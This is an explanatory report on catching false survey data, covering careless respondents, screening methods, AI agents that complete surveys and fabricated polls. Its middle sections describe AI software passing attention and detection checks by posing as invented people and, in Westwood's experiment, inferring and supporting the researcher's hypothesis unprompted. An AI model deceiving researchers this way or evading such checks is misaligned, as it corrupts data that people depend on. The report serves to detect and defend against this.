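These measures reduce repeat entries, but they don't stop a real person from clicking at random. Two common checks flag people who finish very quickly and people who choose the same option all the way down the page. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a study for Pew, Mercer (2026) notes that both checks miss most bogus respondents.

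Trap questions ask about something that is untrue of almost everyone. Litman and colleagues asked 600 people whether they knew the meaning of "wuttlet", an invented word, and 11.9% said they did. In answer to another question, 5.8% said they had suffered a fatal heart attack. Such questions catch people who say yes to everything but miss those who always say no, so it helps to include a question whose only sensible answer is yes, such as whether someone filling in an online survey has ever used the internet. Litman and colleagues also tested attention and basic English by showing people a word and asking which of four others was closest in meaning.

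An attention check can also screen out honest people. Someone who has survived a heart attack might miss the word "fatal" in a question about heart attacks and answer yes, and a health survey that dropped her would lose a genuine patient. Litman and colleagues recommend first testing each check on people known to be attentive, and keeping it only if the vast majority pass. A check should also not depend on memory, education or cultural knowledge. Their study used questions that about 95% or more of attentive people answered correctly.

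Small error rates add up when a survey uses several screening questions. If 5% of attentive people fail each of three questions, and the failures are independent, a rule that removes anyone with at least one mistake removes 14% of attentive people. Removing only people with at least two mistakes would keep most of that 14%, but it would also keep more careless people.

### Did people really drink bleach?

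In May 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, used an opt-in survey of 502 adults to investigate a rise in calls to poison centres. Gharpure, Hunter and colleagues (2020) reported the results in *Knowledge and Practices Regarding Safe Household Cleaning and Disinfection for COVID-19 Prevention*. To avoid infection, 39% of respondents reported using at least one high-risk cleaning practice in the past month, such as washing food with bleach (19%) or putting household cleaner on their skin (18%). Four percent reported drinking or gargling diluted bleach, and the same share reported doing so with soapy water and with other cleaning products. Each 4% was about 20 respondents, who represented some 10 million adults. The article listed four limitations, including that people might have hidden risky behaviour, which would make the figures too low,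 but it did not mention careless answers.

Litman and colleagues repeated the survey in June and July 2020 with the same wording and sample provider, and again found about 4% for each of these three questions. This time they added checks, which 23% of the June sample and 33% of the July sample failed. In June, 37.9% of those who failed reported drinking or gargling at least one of the products, compared with 1.3% of those who passed.

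The paper's summary attributes all reported ingestion to problematic respondents. The June figures don't quite support this, because 1.3% of those who passed the trap and attention questions, about six people, still reported ingestion. In July, 55 people, or 8% of the sample, reported drinking or gargling a product. The same kinds of questions removed 43 of them. The remaining 12 made up 2.5% of all the respondents who passed. The researchers asked these 12 whether they had meant to say yes. Nine did not confirm it, and two said they had swallowed the product by accident. The last one claimed to weigh 1,900 pounds and typed a string of random letters when asked to explain.

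Trap questions alone would therefore have left a figure that still implied millions of people. The follow-up questions brought it to zero, but only people who had said yes received them, so they could lower the count but not raise it. Somebody who had gargled bleach and clicked "no" by mistake had no chance to correct the answer. Still, nobody in the July sample gave a believable account of drinking cleaner to prevent infection, while others readily described things like spraying their clothes with alcohol. One person who had reported swallowing soapy water was remembering a childhood punishment for swearing. The evidence supports the researchers' more careful conclusion that the practice was too rare for a national survey to detect.

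It is less clear how the 39% figure would change without the people who failed the checks. More than 5% of the people who passed still reported several of the milder practices, but some of them had counted ordinary soap as household cleaner. The CDC team had also found that 39% of people with high-risk practices reported health effects, against 16% of other people. In the July repeat, dangerous cleaning explained 14.7% of the variation in reported symptoms among those who failed the checks and almost none among everyone else. Much of the apparent link between these practices and health effects may therefore have come from people who say yes to everything.

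Several of the researchers work for CloudResearch, which sells survey screening, and the study's word test uses the same method as the company's product. They therefore have a commercial interest in showing that unscreened surveys give misleading results. However, they have published their data and code, and the follow-up answers are persuasive even if one doubts the product.

### Flagging cases in a finished survey

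Many surveys used to train models contain no trap questions, and it is too late to add any. An analyst can instead look for respondents who give unlikely answers to several questions unrelated to the study's subject, such as their height or how often they eat carrots. The analyst then recalculates the result without the most suspicious respondents to see how much it changes.

Robinson-Cimpian (2014), in *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders*, applied this approach to a survey of 11,829 students in grades 9 to 12. He compared students by sexual identity, gender identity and physical disability, and found that every estimated gap was extremely sensitive to mischievous respondents. According to Education Week (2014), he explained that they distort comparisons involving small groups the most. Suppose 100 students in a school district of 10,000 have a physical disability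 and 50 pranksters also claim one. The pranksters are only 0.5% of all students but a third of those who report a disability. If half of them also claim to use hard drugs, and 5% of all other students really do, the survey shows drug use of 20% among disabled students when the true figure is 5%.

A result that is sensitive to screening may still be true. Minority students may have unusual lives, so a method that treats unusual answers as pranks could remove students whose difficulties a health department needs to know about. Some researchers who study the health of sexual minorities have objected to the method for this reason. Later work by the same researcher, now publishing as Joseph Cimpian, suggests that the effect of screening depends on the question. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that when he compared heterosexual students with lesbian, gay, bisexual and questioning students, screening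 hardly changed the gaps in bullying, sadness and suicidal thoughts.

The analyst can also choose among many rules for flagging suspicious respondents, and could pick the one that gives the result she hoped for. NYU Steinhardt's *Mischievous Responders* describes a registered report that Cimpian and his colleagues have since published on this subject. For a registered report, a journal reviews the method before the researchers know the results, which makes it harder to adjust the rules afterwards.

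### Three screens on one sample

Mercer compared trap questions, automated prescreening and voter-file matching on the same 11,114 US adults. They came from an opt-in marketplace and took the survey in November 2024, just after the presidential election. He let everyone finish, then worked out whom each method would have removed and weighted each remaining group separately to match the US population. CloudResearch supplied both the sample and the prescreening system, but Pew published the study. Pew uses only random samples, so it has a stake in how they compare with opt-in ones, but that matters less here because the study compares screens on a single opt-in sample.

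The survey included four trap questions. Six per cent of people said they used Fizzypress, an invented social network, and 9% said they had received payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a rare type of icebreaker. If these answers had been unrelated, about 29% of people would have said yes at least once. Only 18% did, because the same people often said yes to more than one question.

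The prescreening system, Sentry, asks a few questions before a survey begins and examines the person's device, browser and location. Nearly half of the sample, 5,369 people, failed at least one of its checks. Of these, 70% wrote an unsuitable answer to an open-ended question, 47% said yes too readily, and only 7% failed a check for fraud.

For voter-file matching, Pew asked respondents for their name and address and looked them up in a commercial database of nearly all registered voters. Only 49% agreed to give their details, and Pew found 73% of those people in the database. The method therefore removed 64% of the sample, and about four in five of those removed had declined to give their details.

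Mercer could not know which answers were false, so he used three indirect measures. The simplest was how many people said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. He also had a language model sort answers to an open-ended question about what politicians should know, after a test in which it agreed with human coders 89% of the time. Problematic answers included gibberish, praise for an unnamed product, and text that an AI had evidently written, though subtler AI answers may have gone undetected.

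The remaining measure was the order effect. Careless people tend to choose options near the top of a list, so Mercer compared the answers of the half of the sample that saw the options in reverse order with those of the other half. On one question, 43% said undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally when that option came first, and 34% when it came second. If everyone had read the question carefully, the two figures would have been about the same.

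| Result | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sample removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Problematic open-ended answers | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average order effect over 13 questions | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Lead for Kamala Harris | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

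Trap questions and prescreening both helped, but two of the measures overstate how much because they resemble what the screens look for. People who say yes to everything fail trap questions, and the prescreening system already rejects bad open-ended answers. The order effect is a fairer test because neither method selects on it directly. On that measure, prescreening did slightly worse than four trap questions, although it removed about 3,400 more people.

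Voter-file matching made two of the measures worse. Most of the people who declined to give their contact details were careful respondents who perhaps valued their privacy. Only 3% of them said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give their details. Careless respondents could say yes to that request too. Looking people up in the database did little to correct this, since the figure was still 12% among those Pew matched. Some bogus respondents had evidently given real names and addresses, possibly other people's.

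The effect was stronger in some groups. Among respondents who gave their age as 18 to 29, the share saying yes to at least 10 questions rose from 10% to 25% after matching, and the order effect on the immigration question rose from 15 points to 29. As a way to remove false answers from this sample, voter-file matching was worse than not matching at all, though a pollster may still want it for other reasons, such as learning whether people voted in past elections.

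### Why the vote estimate became less accurate

Before screening, the survey showed Trump and Harris tied at 48% each. Trump won by about two points. After screening, the survey put Harris ahead by 3, 6 or 7 points, depending on the method, so every method moved the estimate further from the election result.

Trap questions removed 18% of the sample and left a group that favoured Harris by 3 points. The whole sample was tied, so the mixing formula from the previous section implies that the removed people favoured Trump by about 14 points. This figure is approximate because Mercer reweighted each group and not everybody voted. It fits his other findings that people with problematic open-ended answers favoured Trump by 29 points and people who said yes to 10 or more questions favoured him by 30.

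The survey varied the order of the candidates, so these people were not just choosing the first name on the list. Careless respondents can also favour Democrats. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, people who said yes to 10 or more questions claimed to have voted for Joe Biden by margins of 34 to 51 points in three opt-in samples. Mercer suggests that many of them name whoever won.

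According to this explanation, the unscreened survey came close to the right result because false votes for Trump offset an excess of Harris supporters among the genuine respondents. This fits the results for trap questions and prescreening well. It is less convincing for voter-file matching, which left a higher proportion of people who said yes to everything and still produced the largest Harris lead. The shift after matching probably has more to do with which genuine voters were willing to give their names.

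The unscreened answers matched the election result best, but only because their errors offset each other on this question and in this election. The match is therefore not a good reason to skip screening. In a survey about 2020, the false votes would have gone to Biden and added to any excess of Democrats. A model trained on the unscreened answers would also have learned from people who claimed to use Fizzypress and to have visited the Space Station, even if its forecast of the national vote looked good.

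Screening also moved reported turnout further from the best available estimate. Before screening, 84% of people who said they were registered also said they had voted, compared with an estimate of about 77%. Trap questions and prescreening each raised the figure to 87%. The option for having voted came last in the list, where careless respondents were less likely to choose it, so removing those respondents increased reported turnout.

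A model builder therefore needs several tests of a screen, and should choose them before seeing how the screen changes her main result. At least one test should use something the screen doesn't select on, such as the order effect. Comparisons with trusted reference data should cover several unrelated questions, because two errors are unlikely to offset each other on all of them.

### Genuine people who fail the checks

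Trap questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than those who said they were non-Hispanic white, and prescreening flagged them 19 points more often. Both methods were also especially likely to flag people who said they were under 30. These figures don't show that young or Hispanic people answer surveys badly, because age and ethnicity were self-reported and may be false.

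Bogus respondents have reasons to say they are young or Hispanic. Researchers often look for people in these groups, so claiming to belong to one may qualify a respondent for more paid surveys. Surveys also tend to ask about Hispanic origin with a yes/no question, and bogus respondents tend to say yes. Suppose 100 Hispanic people take a survey and 5 of them fail a check. Another 40 people falsely say they are Hispanic, and 36 of them fail. The survey would then show a 29% failure rate among "Hispanic" respondents, although the rate among real Hispanic people was 5%.

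Probability samples, where invented identities are much rarer, support this explanation. In a 2023 Pew study, 19% of opt-in respondents who said they were Hispanic answered yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, compared with between 1% and 2% of those in the probability samples. A check may still be unfair to a particular group, for instance by requiring fluent English. Researchers can find out by testing it on people whose identity they have confirmed independently.

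When most survey responses are genuine, even a good screen removes many of them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are false, and a screen removes 80% of the false responses and 10% of the genuine ones. It removes 80 false responses and 90 genuine ones. The false share of the sample falls from 10% to 2.4%, but more than half of the removed responses were genuine.

If those 90 people resemble everyone else, removing them only makes the sample smaller, but often they don't. Voter files leave out many people who aren't registered, so a model of the whole population would miss some of the people it is supposed to describe. McDuff and colleagues decided against logic questions in their survey because Long COVID often affects thinking and memory. Such questions could have removed the most severely affected patients, leaving a model to learn from healthier ones. The team also recognised that some genuine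 patients would fail the check for repeat entries because they had forgotten taking part before.

The Long COVID researchers learned that they had wrongly removed some patients when those patients wrote to ask why the next questionnaire hadn't arrived. The team then compared its manual decisions with a later set of automated rules and found 35 more people it had probably removed wrongly. It sent them the second questionnaire about 11 weeks after the first, instead of the planned one week. Most people who take an anonymous survey never hear that a researcher has dropped their answers, so they have no reason to complain.

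Builders can keep these mistakes reversible by marking suspicious responses instead of deleting them, as Mercer did. They can then train the model with and without the marked responses and compare its predictions for each group. If the predictions for older patients change a lot, for example, someone should review the flagged responses from older people before choosing a version.

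## Judging the threat from software that answers surveys

Checks for careless respondents rely on catching mistakes, such as claiming to have visited the Space Station. AI respondents make few such mistakes. Researchers disagree about how many AI respondents real surveys contain, partly because they use the same terms for different things.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish three kinds of AI involvement. In the mildest, a person takes the survey but has a chatbot write some of the answers. In the second, someone gives software a survey link and the software completes the whole survey. In the third, the hardest to achieve, software works unnoticed inside a survey company's panel, the pool of people the company has signed up and keeps records on. That software would have to get through sign-up, find surveys and build a believable history without a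 person's help. Evidence that one of these happens is not evidence for the others.

### Answers written with a chatbot

Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 people on Prolific, a company that recruits survey-takers for researchers. About two-thirds said they had never used a language model to answer open-ended questions, a quarter said they sometimes did, and fewer than 10% said they did so very often. The most common reason for using one was to get help expressing their thoughts. An answer written this way may still report what the person thinks, but it is a false record if the model also supplied the opinion.

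Asking people not to use chatbots only partly works. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites an experiment in which up to 24% used one anyway. It also reports "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45% of submissions to the researchers' own studies. The later journal version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, instead reports that 45% of people in a pilot study tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Trying to copy or paste is much weaker evidence of chatbot use, since somebody might copy a question to translate it.

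Programs that claim to recognise AI-written text don't settle whether a survey answer is genuine either. In *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2025) identified 49 suspiciously similar answers. A commercial detector rated 38 of them as 100% AI-generated, four as partly so and seven as 0%, although some of those seven closely resembled the rest. Nobody knows who wrote any of the answers. The team ran the detector only on answers it already suspected, so the test can't show how often the detector would flag an honest person's answer. The team learned more by comparing answers. One participant in South Africa and another in the United States told almost the same story about a programming problem, a similarity that a detector reading one answer at a time would miss.

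Human readers also struggle to recognise AI-generated text. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a study in which they correctly identified it only 40.45% of the time. In Pew's comparison of screening methods, the human coders originally marked probable AI answers as relevant, and Mercer added a separate category for them afterwards. The 89% agreement between the coders and the language model that sorted the answers therefore doesn't measure how well either could spot AI-written text.

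### What Westwood's software passed

Much of the current alarm comes from an experiment in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), published in the journal PNAS in November 2025. Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. On a question with instructions for people to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It also passed logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleth" questions, which are easy for software but too hard for most people, so a good answer reveals that the respondent is software.

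The software's answers suited the invented person it was playing. When Westwood asked it for the capitals of US states, it got 95.5% right as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30% right as someone who had not finished high school. Westwood concedes that its overall score of 74.8% was unrealistically high.

Answers like these could mislead a predictive model differently from careless ones. Among the invented people, 94.3% of those over 65 owned their home and none of those under 30 did. Some real people under 30 own homes, so a model trained on many such records would overestimate the link between age and ownership. Trap questions would not catch this, because each record looks reasonable alone. Westwood also found that the software could infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it, even without being instructed to.

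Journalists sometimes claimed more than this. In *This AI mimics humans so perfectly it can corrupt public opinion polls*, Thubron applied the 99.8% figure to more than 43,000 tests and wrote that the software made no errors on reCAPTCHA, a common test for telling people from software. Westwood had not tried to pass reCAPTCHA, because that would have meant paying black-market services.

The experiment shows that software can complete a survey someone gives it. Leib Litman, co-founder of the screening company CloudResearch, compares this to taking money from a piggy bank rather than a bank vault, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Rothschild and colleagues likewise point out that Westwood never tested his software against the defences of companies such as Prolific, which follow each account over time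 and look for unusual patterns across surveys.

They also object that Westwood has withheld his code, so nobody else can check the results. Publishing it would help fraudsters, which is a reasonable argument for keeping it private, but he could still let independent researchers test it under supervision. His critics have interests of their own, since one of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it. PNAS, which gave Westwood's paper one of its annual prizes, rejected the critics' reply in May 2026, and they posted it unchanged. Neither the prize nor the rejection settles whether such software could survive in a panel, because nobody in this exchange tested that.

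### How a few dozen responses could change a poll's leader

According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), adding between 10 and 52 false responses would have changed the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 US election. Newspapers repeated this figure most. At five cents each, 52 responses would cost $2.60.

So few false responses can change the leader because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a one-point lead is 15 people, so 16 false responses for the other candidate reverse the order. Reversing a ten-point lead would take 151. The 16 responses move the lead by about one point, but random sampling error in the lead is about five points either way, so a careful reader would have called the race a tie with or without them.

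A small bias does more harm if somebody introduces it into many polls at once. Averaging the polls would not remove a bias they share, so a model that combines them could produce a wrong estimate with high confidence. However, the Dartmouth figure describes only the effect the responses would have once they were in the sample. It does not include the cost of getting them there or show whether anyone has done it.

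### Searching real panels

Westwood and Frederick (2026) looked for evidence in the field, and the title of their short PNAS article calls AI contamination "real and substantial". Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, describe it as an initial audit of one platform, based on typing speed and pasting. Rothschild and colleagues complain that the article doesn't provide the questionnaire, the sampling method or the analysis. They add that the audit apparently included none of the usual steps to discourage chatbot use, so the rate of AI use it found is probably higher than most researchers would see. Pasting is also weak evidence of an AI respondent, since a person with a chatbot open in another window pastes too.

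Westwood and Frederick were replying to Van der Stigchel and colleagues, who had suggested that software might already have entered one of their own Prolific datasets. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel's group has since accepted another researcher's demonstration that the group's markers, such as patterns in response times, were not enough to establish that it had.

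Prolific paid for a much larger study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which covers 5,200 people in 13 samples from ten platforms. Prolific's detector flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, and 1% or fewer everywhere else. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector flagged about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk and under 1% of about 4,800 from the other 12 samples, but describes the 13 samples as 13 companies.

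Andrew Gordon, who led the study, told Retraction Watch that in a test the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With samples this small, the true error rates could each be as high as about 2.4%, so a field rate below 1% is hard to tell apart from zero. The test used four commercial agents and one that Prolific had built, so the result may not apply to software designed to avoid the detector.

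The flagged responses scored low on consistency and comprehension, whereas real AI agents beat human respondents on nearly every measure. Gordon concludes that the detector mostly found old-fashioned scripted bots, which seems plausible. But the detector could still have missed better software, because its responses would look like excellent human ones.

Gordon and one co-author work for Prolific, and a third has advised the company. The other authors are academics who said Prolific had not paid them. Westwood declined to take part, citing Prolific's financial stake, and objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific has not released its detector. Westwood's own secrecy has the same defence, that publication would help fraudsters, and the same drawback. The study also recruited only people with high approval ratings, so a buyer who doesn't filter by rating may get worse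 results.

### A measurement with a human baseline

Zhang and colleagues did more to check their AI-detection tests. They gave a survey containing 12 of them to 211 people in person, so they knew these respondents were human. They kept only the five tests that fewer than 2% of these people failed and that caught more than 40% of ordinary commercial AI agents. People failed some of the other tests so often that using them online would have produced a false alarm. The five included a check for unusual typing patterns, a hard question that software answers too well, and instructions in text that people can't see.

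Among the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. Some of the failures online must therefore also be false alarms, and a standard correction allows for this:

AI share = (failure rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The last column of the table applies this correction to the published figures, assuming that the tests catch every AI respondent.

| Sample | People | Failed typing test | Failed any of five tests | Implied AI share |
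|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% | 4% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% | 9% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% | 10% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% | 12% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 18% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% | 40% |

These shares are rough estimates. With 200 people, the failure rate on Prolific could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 10%, and it does not differ significantly from the in-person rate. The correction also assumes that people at home fail as rarely as people with a research assistant nearby, but people at home can look up answers and paste text. If some of them failed for those reasons, the true AI shares would be lower than these estimates.

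The actual shares of AI respondents would be higher if the tests missed some. The tests caught every commercial agent that worked alone, including those that used an extended version of Westwood's instructions. This doesn't prove that they would catch Westwood's own software, which imitates human typing and which nobody else has been able to test. When a person helped one of the commercial agents, the tests caught only two-thirds of its attempts, though a flaw in the survey may partly explain the misses. At that detection rate, the implied share of AI respondents would be about 6% on Prolific and 60% on MTurk.

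Both field studies found that MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, was by far the worst platform. Their results differ for the other platforms, including Prolific, where one study puts the rate at 1% or less and the other at 6%. Part of the gap may come from real people using chatbots. The hidden-instruction test raised Prolific's failure rate from 2.5% to 6.0%, and a person who copies a whole question into a chatbot could copy the hidden text too. Such copying can't easily explain why 11.8% of the Qualtrics sample failed the typing test alone.

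Zhang and colleagues also measured how the flagged responses affected a survey result. At the end of the survey, they asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person, and excluding the flagged responses lowered the MTurk average to 1.22. About three-quarters of the gap therefore came from responses that failed the tests. But this question was unusually likely to show an effect, because people who let software answer for them presumably see less wrong with it. Excluding the same responses might hardly have changed the average answer to a question about flu vaccines.

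### What to require when buying a survey

An expert who knew all of these tests built the agent that did best against them, and they never detected it. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1, so nobody would use it to earn money. But somebody who wanted to change a close poll might pay $324 for 52 responses. The main obstacle for that person is getting 52 accounts into the sample.

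A buyer should ask how the survey company ties each account to one person, and whether it checks again later. Litman's team found people buying and selling MTurk accounts on Facebook, so an identity check at sign-up may be weak evidence of who uses the account now. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says the company uses "bank-grade ID verification". Even a perfect identity check shows only that the account belongs to a real person, who could still let software write the answers.

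Limits on entries make each identity less valuable. The buyer can allow one response per verified person and ask the company to cap how many surveys an account takes in a day. A strict cap would remove many genuine respondents, however, because 40% of people in the Prolific survey about chatbot use had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours. For the same reason, a high count alone is poor evidence that software is answering.

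Some signs are visible only across surveys. An account may give an age of 24 in one and 61 in another, or a group of accounts may join the same surveys minutes apart and give similar answers. A single buyer can't see these patterns, so the company has to run the checks and report which accounts it flagged. General claims about accuracy are a poor substitute for these checks. In *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026), Prolific reports 100% accuracy from internal testing. Litman says CloudResearch can identify AI agents almost perfectly, but 10.8% of people on CloudResearch's own panel failed Zhang's tests. Litman's claim and Zhang's result could both be right if most of those who failed were people using chatbots, but a buyer who needs people's own words would still have a problem.

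The buyer should use several different kinds of test within the survey, change them between surveys and try each one first on people she knows to be human. For a health survey, those people should include some who dictate their answers or use screen readers, because their unusual typing or responses to hidden text could make them look like software. On the figures above, nearly two in five flagged responses on Prolific would come from genuine people, compared with about one in thirty on MTurk, so the same flag is much weaker evidence on a platform where software submits fewer of the responses.

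If somebody would gain from changing a survey's result, a small probability sample is a better safeguard than another detector, because researchers select the participants and an outsider can't add 52 more. A selected participant might still ask a chatbot for help, as *Public opinion trends in American society* acknowledges.

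## Checking survey data that someone else supplies

Survey suppliers, or their interviewers, sometimes invent answers. Screening individual respondents does little to catch this, because whoever writes the records can give every invented person the right answer to a trap question. A model builder who buys survey data therefore has to check the dataset as a whole and the supplier.

### Two invented polling firms

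In the summer of 2026, an unknown US firm called Median Strategies released a poll showing Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor. Crowley won by half a point. Another of the firm's polls put Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass nearly 12 points ahead of a challenger, and Bass cited it as a sign of momentum. According to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026), the firm admitted in August that it had faked both polls, calling them a "short-term social experiment".

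*Another fraudulent pollster is out of business* (Clement, 2026) reports that the firm confessed when a Los Angeles Times reporter asked to speak to its pollster. PBS News reported that The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne, which both collect and average other firms' polls, had already left out the firm's results because it wouldn't say who ran it.

Wedgewood Polls, which released its first poll in June, gave better answers. It told the New York Times who its pollsters were, how they drew and weighted their samples, and who paid for the work. FiftyPlusOne received two names and confirmed that one belonged to someone with polling experience. But confirming that someone has worked in polling doesn't prove that they are the person answering the emails. Talking Points Memo's *New Developments in the Expanding “Wedgewood” Polling Scandal!* raises the possibility that somebody was impersonating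 real people. It also links the vetting to another polling firm, SoCal Strategies, whose website and accounts vanished that October.

By then the New York Times had listed 15 Wedgewood releases, and Decision Desk HQ, another aggregator, had listed 17. Real Clear Politics told Clement that it had excluded Wedgewood because the firm had no track record, no staff list and a website that looked like a placeholder. This cruder rule worked better than a detailed questionnaire, though it would also exclude an honest new firm.

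### What exposed the Wedgewood data

In October FiftyPlusOne received a tip, this time with evidence, that Wedgewood was inventing data. FiftyPlusOne asked for the raw file behind a new Mississippi Senate poll that put the Republican, Cindy Hyde-Smith, 4 points ahead of the Democrat, Scott Colom. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, describe what they found.

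Wedgewood said it had used Pollfish, a platform that recruits volunteers through apps and rewards sites, and had set no quotas. Yet its 511 respondents were 67% white and 31% Black, fairly close to the 60% and 37% that FiftyPlusOne considered reasonable for the state. That was suspicious for a sample of volunteers, although a random sample of the same size would usually come even closer to the true Black share. FiftyPlusOne therefore paid Pollfish $900 for 600 interviews of its own. In that sample, white and Black respondents each made up 48%.

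The weighting supported the same conclusion. A survey's design effect measures how much weighting increases the variance of its results. Wedgewood's was 1.18, so its 511 answers would be about as precise as 433 from a simple random sample. A large academic election survey in 2024 had a design effect of 2.4 among confirmed voters, which would make 511 answers only as precise as 213.

Two columns unrelated to politics, the respondent IDs and interview numbers that Pollfish assigns, gave stronger evidence. In FiftyPlusOne's own data, about half of the IDs began with a hyphen, and the interview numbers rose almost perfectly with completion time. In Wedgewood's file, all 511 IDs had nine digits and no hyphen, and the interview numbers bore no relation to completion time. If half of genuine IDs have a hyphen, the chance that all 511 lack one is about 1 in 10¹⁵⁴.

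Such a tiny probability rules out chance, but not an innocent change to the file, such as a spreadsheet dropping hyphens. It is harder to see how a spreadsheet would also remove every ten-digit ID and scramble the order of the interviews. FiftyPlusOne confirmed the expected patterns with Pollfish and found them in another pollster's data too. When FiftyPlusOne raised its concerns with Wedgewood, the firm admitted on 20 October that most of its releases were not based on real data. Wedgewood called its work an experiment, but it had collected donations for its polls and confessed only when it was about to be exposed.

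### How far the false polls moved the averages

The averages moved only slightly. The Western Journal's *Polling Group Trusted by Mainstream Outlets Admits Its Polls Were Fake* (2026) quotes the forecaster Nate Silver, who found that Wedgewood's polls were about one point better for Democrats than the consensus. By the bias formula, two such polls among ten would move a simple average by 0.2 points. Silver's largest change was in Michigan, where the Democrat's lead fell from 3.6 points to 3.0, partly because he added a genuine poll at the same time.

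Blaze News' *'DON'T TRUST THE POLLS'* (2026) quotes two other forecasters. Decision Desk HQ saw no change in its projected seat totals or in either party's chances of controlling Congress. The Economist's estimate of the Democrats' chance in Mississippi fell from 7.1% to 5.5%. Invented numbers near the consensus have little effect on an average, and they attract little attention for the same reason.

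Colom then won Mississippi by just over 8,000 votes, according to Los Angeles Times' *Mississippi saw a spike in ‘inactive’ voters for the midterms* (2026). Removing the false poll had therefore moved the Economist's forecast further from the result, much as screening out careless respondents had done in Pew's 2024 survey. The poll was still worthless as evidence, and the outcome shows that a plausible headline figure is little proof that anybody did the interviews.

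False polls may have affected people's decisions more than they affected polling averages. In June, Wedgewood put Mallory McMorrow, a candidate in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, at 9%, and six days later she suspended her campaign. She says donations dried up after the poll. Ynetnews' *‘It killed us’* notes that other polls also had her trailing, so nobody can say how much this one contributed.

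The numbers also reached chatbots, which look up web pages when they answer. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) found Wedgewood's figures in 869 of about 152,000 answers from seven AI platforms and search tools, covering 15 of the 63 races the group followed. The citations never included Wedgewood's own website. The group concludes that the figures came through aggregators' tables, which is likely. Its counts for individual sites are weaker evidence, because an answer can cite several pages and take the figure from only one. For example, the group lists Real Clear Politics' polling site as a source in 261 of the answers, although Real Clear Politics says it never carried the polls.

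### When real people supply false answers

Commercial market research has a related problem. In April 2025, US federal prosecutors in New Hampshire announced wire fraud conspiracy charges against eight people linked to two survey companies. According to the indictment, they billed clients about $10 million for fraudulent data, some of it produced by people recruited and coached to pose as genuine respondents. If so, real people clicked through the questionnaires, and the IDs and timings could have looked normal.

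A supplier can also change only the answers that matter and leave the rest of the file genuine. FiftyPlusOne permanently banned a pollster called The Public Sentiment Institute after the pollster admitted inventing some respondents' vote choices. The surest way to find such changes is to compare the supplier's file with a copy directly from the survey platform.

Comparing survey results with outside records can expose false answers, even ones the supplier doesn't know about. In a YouGov survey for the Bible Society, a British charity, the share of 18- to 24-year-olds in England and Wales who said they went to church at least monthly rose from 4% in 2018 to 16% in 2024. Church of England figures showed attendance below its pre-pandemic level, and another long-running survey was also inconsistent with the rise. Lamb (2026) reports in *No miraculous rebirth of UK churchgoing, polling firm admits*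 that YouGov eventually found fraudulent respondents in the 2024 data and apologised, and the charity withdrew its report.

The bias formula gives a rough estimate of how many false records this would have taken. If the true figure was still 4% and every false respondent claimed to go to church, 12.5% of the young people's records would have had to be false. If only half of them did, 26% would have had to be false. Neither share is implausible, given that YouGov's chief scientist said the company should have excluded about half of the under-30s in its Holocaust poll.

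Outside totals rarely cover exactly the same people as a survey. The Church of England counts one denomination and all ages, so its figures cast doubt on the reported revival but didn't disprove it. A supplier can also look up published totals and copy them. It therefore helps to include a few questions that the buyer can check against records the supplier hasn't seen, such as a clinic's own count of flu vaccinations.

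### Results that vary too little

Genuine survey results fluctuate even when opinion is steady. If true support stays at 50%, weekly polls of 600 people have a standard deviation of about 2 points from sampling alone. Each poll has roughly a 38% chance of landing within one point of 50%, and the chance that twelve in a row do so is about 1 in 126,000. Someone fabricating polls may well produce such a run because they expect steady opinion to give steady results.

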